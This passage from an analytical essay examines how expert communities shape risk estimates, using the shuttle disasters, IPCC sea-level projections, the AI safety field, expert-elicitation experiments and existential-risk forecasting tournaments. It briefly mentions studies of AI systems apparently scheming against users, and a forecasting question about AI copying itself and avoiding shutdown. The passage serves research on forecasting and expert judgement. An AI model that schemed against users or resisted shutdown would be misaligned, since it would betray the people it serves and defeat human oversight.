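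Each time a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. But each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design. The damage NASA tolerated could therefore grow for years without anyone deciding to relax the standard.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the damage did not alarm the engineers. A flight with erosion was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely, and other damage happened so often that it looked normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty, used as an extra sealant, that seemed to work because the shuttle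 kept coming back. Senior reviewers at several levels of approval could not easily correct these beliefs because they relied on the project groups' analysis.

Rank mattered most on the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at the company that made the boosters objected that the forecast cold might affect the O-rings, but they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe, and the managers went ahead. The managers had answered Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough by putting the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait.

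Feynman suspected that managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or sincerely believed in it. Vaughan's evidence favours sincerity, but it comes partly from official documents, which people often write to justify decisions and which may make an organisation look more rule-abiding than it was. In her account, engineers as well as managers had come to accept the O-ring erosion. Someone could think a shuttle had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and still sign the form that allowed it to fly.

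In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from pieces of insulating foam. The official investigation found the same pattern of decisions that Vaughan had described in the Challenger case. But Vaughan worked for the investigating board and wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, so the finding supports her account less strongly than an independent one would.

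The most useful comparison is with the NASA group that wrote the shuttle's flight software, where Feynman found no such drift. An independent team tested each program as a demanding customer would, and programmers treated any error it found as very serious. The software group faced some of the same pressure to save money, so pressure alone doesn't explain what happened to the boosters. The separate testing team may have made the difference, but this is only a plausible guess based on one software group and one booster project.

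### Ice sheets in the 2007 climate report

An expert community can also produce a low estimate by leaving out what it cannot quantify. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea from Greenland and Antarctica at the rates of recent years, and left out any rapid acceleration. The IPCC said so beside the range, and added that if the flow increased in line with temperature, the upper end would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. It could not rule out a larger increase, but thought it knew too little to give a likelihood or an upper limit.

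The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. The ranges differed partly because the reports used different dates and treated uncertainty differently. Scientists had meanwhile become less sure about the ice, so the new report's lower maximum did not mean that the worst case had become less bad. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks and the glaciers behind it sped up, which the ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce.

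Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC authors and read the panel's documents to find out why it stopped projecting the future of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), they attributed the change partly to new science and partly to how the panel chose its authors and how the writing groups worked together. In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer and colleagues widened the study to include assessments of acid rain and ozone. They argued that assessors value consensus highly, which makes it harder to report possibilities they disagree about.

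In 2007 the IPCC roughly followed the rule that a number needs a trusted model behind it. The rule is reasonable because it protects readers from invented precision. However, leaving one source of water out of a sea-level total gives the same result as setting that source to zero, and people who quote the total usually drop the note explaining the omission. Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios was meant to prevent this, but the IPCC would have needed a figure to put in it.

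Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer proposed a more general explanation in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013). They argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who announces a dramatic result therefore risks looking less credible than one who announces a mild result, and needs stronger evidence before colleagues will accept it. Brysse and colleagues pointed to several effects of warming that IPCC reports had underestimated, and acknowledged overestimates too.

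This is evidence of a tendency, but its strength is hard to judge because Brysse and colleagues did not draw their examples at random from all IPCC projections. The three studies also share authors, and Oppenheimer has written for the IPCC, which gave him good access but also a stake in the argument. In 2013 the panel did allow for rapid ice flow, and its range for 2100 under the highest emissions reached 98 centimetres. This shows that the range published in 2007 was a poor guide to what informed scientists would soon consider possible, but not that the panel made a mistake with the evidence it had then.

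### AI safety as a community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how the AI safety field forms its beliefs, without trying to show that any estimate of risk was too high. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, or from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The paper examines how the community develops and passes on its ideas through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

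Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the danger and keeps reading the forums for research ideas. At every stage, the people around the student already think the danger is serious, and those who find the argument weak can leave. Forecasting adds numbers that other members can cite. A prize draws effort to a question as its sponsor has framed it, but it can also reward disagreement. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its published probabilities about AI.

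The study is best read as a history of the period around FTX's collapse in late 2022. It shows how a belief could spread but not how far anyone's estimate moved, since Ahmed and colleagues did not record what people believed before they joined. People who already fear AI are more likely to enter the field, which alone would produce a community with high estimates. The study also does not cover other communities, so it cannot show whether AI safety researchers influence one another more than economists do, for example. Ahmed had earlier worked for the AI Now Institute, where Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of extinction estimates, is now chief scientist. The study's authors were not neutral outsiders, though this is no reason to dismiss their work.

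Later work gives a clearer picture of which harms the field attends to and of the disagreements over which ones to count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers more with risks from capabilities AI systems might develop. Both sets of papers raised concerns about transparency and weak governance. The comparison used only titles and abstracts and left out blog posts, where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, shows that the same split had reached American policy. A 2022 White House document treated discrimination as a safety problem, while a Californian bill used the word "safety" mainly for mass casualties and very large financial losses.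 Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the way the field talks about AI safety doesn't fit the simple idea that it means reducing harm from AI.

### Insularity and deference

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they had to gather many of the papers from laboratories' and researchers' websites. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article Transformer published around the end of 2025, describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers. One funder, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet was criticising a field that its own funder supports. Working on the subject professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, where many researchers post their work, because newcomers must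 also earn the trust of existing members.

Such a group might interpret ambiguous evidence as confirming what it already fears. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues quoted in Transformer, examines experiments that seem to show AI systems scheming against their users. It compares them with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which researchers read more into their animals' signs than was there. Summerfield and colleagues observed that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers on scheming and had long believed that very powerful AI would arrive soon. They took the risk seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

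Pressure inside AI companies can work in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. If they are right, a company's published work could understate the danger even if its safety staff overestimate it. Both accounts are anonymous or nearly so and concern one company.

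People in the field have responded to the charge of insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for research on the newest models. Members also point out that forum discussions are quick, detailed and public, while peer review in computer science is often poor. The network was small partly because most academics had long dismissed the subject as fringe. That is changing, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years. Slow publication and poor review are good reasons for not waiting for journals, but they don't explain why researchers could not ask more outsiders to criticise their work. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer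 was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

The community has also openly debated deference, the practice of adopting someone else's view over one's own. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have distinguished between deferring because another person probably knows better and deferring because a boss or a group expects it. They accept that some deference is sensible because nobody can investigate everything. Their main worry is that hidden deference makes agreement look stronger than it is. If ten researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but nine of them took the figure from the tenth, an outsider will mistake one opinion for ten. If the tenth researcher then changes her mind, the other nine may go on repeating the old figure.

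Some contributors also noticed that influential people may enjoy hearing their own views from juniors and take the agreement as a sign of good judgement, which gives juniors a reason to adopt those views. A less worried view was that deference does little harm if only juniors defer to seniors, because seniors then form their views independently and no opinion returns to its source looking like new support. This depends on seniors not copying one another, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

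The usual remedy for deference is to ask people to say when they are deferring and to record separately what they would think on their own. When Euan McLean interviewed researchers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), he asked them to avoid deferring to others as far as possible. But someone who has spent years in a community may not be able to tell which of their beliefs came from it, so members can know about the problem and debate it openly without having solved it.

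### Which way the rules push

The shuttle managers treated past success as evidence of safety, which lowered their risk estimates. The climate authors required a trusted model before giving a number, which kept a serious hazard out of their main range. AI safety researchers are willing to put numbers on events that no model covers, and critics think this habit, among people who already share a fear, leads to estimates that are too high. A reader therefore can't correct for a community's influence by always raising or always lowering its estimates.

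The evidence for these three claims varies widely. For the shuttle, there are flight records, estimates from people in different positions, and a later calculation to compare them with. The sea-level projections can be compared with newer ones, but the outcome is decades away. For AI catastrophe, there is no record or agreed calculation, so the claim that the community inflates its estimates remains a suspicion, though its proposed mechanism is plausible. The people who estimate the danger often work on the technology too, as did the physicists who judged the safety of their own particle colliders.

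Another reason for caution is that researchers often choose cases because they ended badly. Vaughan studied the O-rings because a shuttle had exploded. Engineers in many organisations accept small departures from a design, and most of these probably never cause an accident, so nobody writes a history of them. To find out how dangerous the habit is, a researcher would have to list accepted anomalies before anyone knew the results, then count how many ended badly. Researchers also can't test whether bolder engineers would have changed the outcome in 1985. Experiments such as Mark Burgman's, which compared experts' standing with the accuracy of their answers, come closer to a controlled test.

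## Experiments on standing, group discussion and accuracy

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested the belief that senior colleagues are usually closer to the truth, which would justify deferring to them. They called this belief the social expectation hypothesis. Between February and December 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for specialists working in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and related fields. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, from relative novices to people with 40 or 50 years of experience. Of the 124 participants, 123 provided responses.

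### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

Participants first briefly described their training and careers to one another. Each then privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do on test questions. A person's standing was the average score their colleagues gave them.

The test had five to ten factual questions from the group's own field, with answers that the researchers had taken from sources such as unpublished results and regulators' databases. For each question, each expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and how confident they were that the range contained the truth. A facilitator showed everyone's answers and led a discussion, and then the experts privately answered again.

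The experts largely agreed about who would do well. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. In all six workshops, colleagues also tended to give higher ratings to people with more years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Ratings matched closely even in two workshops where people based them on only a one-minute introduction.

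Burgman and colleagues then compared each person's rating with the average error in their best guesses. A negative correlation in the table below means that better-rated experts tended to make smaller errors.

| Workshop | Experts | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
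| 5 | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6 | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that standing cannot be used to find the accurate people in a group. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results do not show that reputation and accuracy are unrelated. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 with 20 people and about 0.55 with 13. A moderate link could easily be non-significant in groups this small, and the correlation in Workshop 5 after discussion narrowly missed significance.

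Nine of the twelve figures are negative. Burgman and colleagues didn't pool the workshops, but averaging their figures with more weight for larger groups gives about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after. By these averages, better-regarded experts were slightly more accurate. Standing accounted for 3 or 4% of the variation in accuracy, so reputation was a poor guide in these workshops, though probably still of some use. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because luck affects scores on a test of five to ten questions and so weakens the measured correlation.

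Discussion helped more, improving the average accuracy of the experts' answers in all six workshops. In Workshop 3, several of the most experienced people improved the most. In every workshop except the fifth, the group's average answer after discussion was about as good as the best-regarded person's answer before it, or better. The group therefore had the advantage of both averaging and a second attempt.

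These results show whether deferring to well-regarded colleagues would make estimates more accurate, but not whether people did defer, because nobody varied a person's standing to see whether the others' answers changed. To test that, researchers have to control what people know about one another's answers.

### Agreement without improvement

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions five times each, including how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's previous average, and for two they saw every previous answer. The researchers paid them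 for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

A piece of algebra explains what can happen in such a group. If x̄ is the average of the answers xᵢ and T is the truth, then

average of (T − xᵢ)² = (T − x̄)² + average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The left side is the average individual error. The terms on the right are the error of the group's average (the collective error) and the spread of the answers (the diversity).

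Suppose the pumps in a fleet of power plants failed 100 times last year, and three engineers guess 60, 110 and 160. Their average, 110, is only 10 too high, although two of the guesses are badly wrong. If the engineers see one another's guesses and move to 105, 110 and 115, the average squared error of the individual guesses falls from about 1,767 to about 117. But their average is still 110, so the group's estimate is no more accurate. The true figure also now lies outside the range of their guesses, so that range would mislead anyone who used it to judge the uncertainty.

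In a similar result from Zurich, students' answers converged when they could see other people's, but their collective error did not fall significantly. As the range of answers narrowed, the true value ended up closer to its edge. Even so, these students became more confident than those who had answered alone.

The collective error did fall slightly, mainly when students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to the kind of average shown. A few students guessed enormous numbers, which pulled the ordinary average far above most answers, so the researchers measured the group's answer by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses. The geometric mean was below the truth on all six questions, so showing students the higher ordinary average happened to push them in the right direction.

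By the same algebra, some of the improvement after discussion in the six workshops could have come from experts moving towards the middle of their group. That would make the average expert more accurate without improving the group's combined answer. Burgman and colleagues used a different measure of error, so the equation doesn't apply exactly, but the same thing can still happen.

*Influence* can be too strong a word for what changed the Zurich students' minds, because the change wasn't purely social shaping. Another student's guess is evidence, and someone unsure of the murder rate has good reason to consider it. Lorenz and colleagues also deliberately left out leaders, persuasion and rank. A real committee would have those pressures, but its members could also explain their reasons, which the students could not.

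### When one person is at the centre

The result surprised some researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) noted that Rowe, Wright and McColl had earlier found that people became more accurate when shown statistics or arguments from their group. Differences in who sees whose answers may explain part of the disagreement.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. In the decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in the centralised ones one person had far more than the rest. People in the control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Participants made simple estimates, such as the number of gumballs in a jar. Becker (2018) reports, in a dissertation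 of the same title, that the average answer improved in the decentralised networks. In the centralised networks, the group's accuracy depended on that of the person at the centre.

A group's average can improve even if nobody knows the answer, provided people far from it move more than people close to it. If the three engineers moved from 60, 110 and 160 to 85, 110 and 120, their average would be 105, half as far from the truth as before. But if the others could see only the estimate of 160, they would move towards it and the average would get worse.

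This is some of the clearest evidence that standing can shape an estimate. People were placed in the network at random, so the person at the centre was no more likely than anyone else to know the answer. Their guess counted for more only because more people saw it. The researcher whose 10% is repeated by nine colleagues is in a similar position, although her colleagues may follow her because she knows more.

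This pattern may not hold for every question. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of centralisation depended on how people's first guesses were distributed, so we cannot predict whether discussion will help from the shape of a network alone. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and most participants were not experts. The experiments show that a mechanism exists, but not how strong it is among engineers or AI researchers.

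### Anonymous rounds and structured discussion

The oldest common remedy is the Delphi method, which tries to let experts learn from one another without knowing whose opinion is whose. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately.
2. An organiser collects the answers and sends back a summary without names. It may contain averages, individual estimates or the arguments behind them.
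3. The experts answer again, and the organiser may repeat the process.
4. The organiser combines the final answers, usually by taking the mean or the median.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group. But if the organiser sends back only an average, the procedure closely resembles one of the conditions in the Zurich experiment, where people converged without learning much. Sending back participants' reasons is more useful because they can reveal a mistake or a fact that others lacked.

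Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, contrast risk estimates with riddles to explain why discussing reasons may not lead a group to the right estimate. Once somebody solves a riddle, the others can see that the answer fits, so the right answer tends to win. People can't recognise a correct risk estimate in this way, so a confident person with a wrong answer may be just as persuasive as somebody with the right one. Rae and Alexander still think discussion can help if it concentrates on sharing information, brings out minority views and lets people revise their answers afterwards.

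The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) does most of this, and the six workshops followed much the same sequence. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. After seeing the group's answers, they discuss them, mainly to clarify what the question means and to exchange evidence. They then give a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the results, typically giving everyone equal weight. Nobody has to agree with the others or defend a changed answer in front of a superior. Ecologists use the protocol widely, and some builders of AI risk models have also adopted it.

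*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, describes a common form of question that Burgman and colleagues also used. Experts choose their own confidence level, so the organiser has to put their ranges on a common scale. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 and she is 60% confident that the answer lies between 20 and 60. To turn this into a 90% range, the organiser multiplies both distances from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5, and gets 15 to 75. Earlier research found that asking in this way reduced overconfidence compared with asking for a fixed 90% range. But the stretching is a rule of thumb, and the expert might have given a different range if asked for a 90% range directly.

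The last step, combining the estimates, also involves a choice that can matter more than the discussion. The highest and lowest estimates for the shuttle, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, have an ordinary average of about 1 in 200 but a geometric mean of about 1 in 3,200. Choosing one over the other changes the combined estimate by a factor of about 16, even though the evidence is the same.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

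Weighting experts equally keeps reputation out of the weights, but it also gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. There are usually 10 to 15 questions, all from the experts' own field, and the organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them.

For every question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert's uncertainty is right, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. A statistical test measures how well the actual proportions sᵢ match these ideal ones, pᵢ. With N questions, the analyst calculates

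2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and finds the probability that an expert with perfectly judged uncertainty would do at least this badly by chance. The model calls this probability statistical accuracy.

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is higher when an expert's answers are more concentrated. An expert's basic weight is the product of the two scores. Analysts often give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy score is below 0.05.

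This made-up example has three experts and 20 test questions, more than usual, to keep the numbers simple. An ideal expert's four intervals would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. The information scores are assumed.

| Expert | Below 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above 95% value | Statistical accuracy | Information | Share of weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
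| Ana | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.83 | 1 | 66% |
| Ben | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.21 | 2 | 34% |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.00001 | 3 | 0% |

Carla gave the most precise answers, but 11 of the 20 true values fell outside her 90% ranges, so she gets no weight, even if she is the most senior of the three. Suppose the organiser wants to know the chance that a dam's leakage will exceed a dangerous level, and Ana's answers imply 10%, Ben's 4% and Carla's 1%. Equal weights give 5%, while Cooke's weights give 0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 4%, or about 8%.

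Performance weights did better than equal weights in 76 of 78 studies that used the classical model, according to Hemming and colleagues. This test favoured performance weights, because the analysts judged the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke tried a fairer test, setting the weights on some of the questions and scoring them on the rest. Performance weights still did better overall, but their statistical accuracy was lower than on the original test.

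Hemming and colleagues did their own comparison with 58 experts in eight groups, who made 13 predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. Only 23 of the experts reached a statistical accuracy of 0.05. The typical group got 0.41 on the model's combined score with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with the best versions of performance weighting. Statistical accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the gain came from narrower ranges. This comparison, too, used the same questions for weighting and scoring. Some individuals did better than their group's average, but their experience and reputation would not have identified them beforehand.

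When there are only 13 questions, one extra miss can greatly reduce an expert's score. An expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten can even fail, because the model puts all nine answers in the same interval, where only about half should fall. The model was designed to judge how people express uncertainty, so somebody who mainly wants good best guesses may be better off with a simple average of the experts' estimates.

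### From test questions to catastrophes

Rae and Alexander doubt that any of these procedures can give trustworthy estimates of rare disasters. They accept that some people may be better than others at judging risk, and that only past performance can identify them. But with rare, severe accidents there is too little past performance to examine. Experts learn to judge well when they get prompt feedback, as weather forecasters do, but nobody gets regular feedback on the chance of a catastrophe. Even insurance underwriters, asked in one study about the kind of mortality risks they handled at work, did only slightly better than lay people.

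Cooke weights experts by their performance on related questions with known answers. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected that such questions mostly measure skill at describing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about reactors but chooses sensible ranges could outscore an overconfident reactor specialist. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to capture this skill, and that there is no reason to think experts lose it when they turn to the real question. The disagreement is hard to settle because the real question usually has no known answer.

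The same difficulty affects people with good general forecasting records. "Superforecasters" earned the name by showing real skill in tournaments about world events, but Rae and Alexander point out that this skill might partly be good knowledge of politics and current affairs. That matters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and specialists about human extinction.

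Cooke's supporters can fairly say that skill on checkable questions is the only forecasting skill anyone can measure. The alternative is often to rely on reputation, which did poorly in the six workshops, or to treat all experts alike. But the test questions check ranges that should miss the true value one time in ten, while estimated probabilities of catastrophe are often far lower. Suppose an expert gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to each of 100 unrelated accidents, and none of them happens. The chance of this result is 90% if the expert is right and 37% if the true risk is ten times higher, so the record is only weak evidence that the expert is right.

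For this reason, test questions are safer for finding bad judges than for certifying good ones. If half of the true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges in her own field, there is good reason to distrust her estimate that a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance. An expert who does well on the same questions may still be wrong about the disaster by a factor of a hundred.

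## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on catastrophic risk

Researchers have used surveys to find out whether specialists with different training or employers judge the same hazard differently. Test questions can identify people who judge uncertainty badly, but they can't show this. The first surveys were about chemicals and nuclear waste, and later ones were about human extinction.

### Disagreement by discipline and employer

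*Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared toxicologists' judgements of chemical risks with the public's. The two groups differed widely, but toxicologists also disagreed with one another, and those in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did. Toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal experiments can predict a chemical's effect on people. This dispute is partly about community rules, since regulators often have little other evidence. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated the survey in Canada, where toxicologists' technical judgements again varied with their employer, and also with their gender and general worldview.

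Scientists were similarly divided over nuclear waste. For *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities or in state and local government also saw more danger than those who worked for federal organisations, private laboratories or business consultancies.

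Such differences could come from knowledge, since a biologist knows more about what radiation does to cells and an engineer about how long a waste container lasts. They could also come from selection, because people who distrust nuclear power are less likely to apply for jobs in it. Or scientists may adopt the views of their colleagues and employers, and only this would be social shaping. A survey that questions each person once can't separate these explanations. A researcher would have to question people before and after they changed jobs. These surveys also dealt mainly with attitudes and general perceptions of risk, so they can't show how much anyone's estimate of an accident's probability would change.

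Paul Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. If he is right, groups should disagree most about events that nobody has observed.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked participants to estimate the probabilities of existential risks. Its organisers knew this would be difficult. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback is slow and short-term events that indicate the long-term outcome are hard to find. Philip Tetlock had run the earlier tournaments that identified the first superforecasters.

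The organisers recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Participants answered questions about the next few years and about 2030, 2050 and 2100, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They could score those predictions immediately, and wanted to test whether accuracy on them is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

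The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results, and the tournament's report adds figures for particular causes. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
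| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The institute observed that the experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so much of the apparent agreement about nuclear war comes from both estimates being small.

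The estimates behind these medians also vary enormously. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction over the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Expertise in computing can't explain a high estimate for engineered viruses. These people may simply rate every hazard highly, a habit that Sjöberg allowed for in his surveys. But they may also think that governments respond badly to emergencies, or that a damaged civilisation would not recover, and either belief would be a reason to give higher estimates for all three.

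Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every danger. This doesn't necessarily mean the lower estimates are better, because people often assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most estimates of extinction were low, anyone with a high estimate who made this assumption would predict the others badly, even if the high estimate was correct. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, did find that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range estimates.

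After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues thought this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They suggested that people had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when there was little chance of an embarrassing result. They noted in support that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only later, so it is weak evidence about motives.

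In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, which they described as written threads among mostly anonymous team members. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the details. Another wished the teams could have held calls.

The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. Their 6% estimate therefore partly reflects the views of a community that already took extinction seriously, and of those members willing to spend months arguing about it. The views of experts who declined to take part are unknown.

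### A longer argument about AI

In *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that the groups had failed to converge because many participants had not met the arguments about AI before and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this idea in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by having 22 people argue only about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were concerned about AI, and the other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical.

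They estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction or a collapse severe enough, for example, to keep the human population below a million for at least a million years. Their median answers were as follows.

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
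| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

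The groups agreed that very capable AI was likely this century and that it might eventually do great harm. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A sceptic could therefore give an estimate of 0.12% and still think AI could do great harm.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to find questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds. They illustrate the value of such a question with a concerned forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She gives some development a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is still

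0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This must be so, because anyone who expects to be less worried on average next year should be less worried now. The question is more useful the more her estimate would differ between its two possible answers.

One of the best questions was whether testers would discover, by 2030, an AI system capable of dangerous behaviour such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

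The most revealing difference was over what counts as evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. These disagreements concern community rules and reference classes, and new facts about AI might not settle them.

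For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could mean that people follow their group, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that if people they trusted changed their minds, participants would take it as a sign of important new evidence. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it didn't vary what participants heard about their peers while keeping the other evidence the same.

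The figures of 25% and 0.1% are also no guide to what experts in general think, because the organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly. They found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. A single figure of 25% also cannot show how firmly someone holds the view, as a Belief and Plausibility range might.

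### How the short-term forecasts turned out

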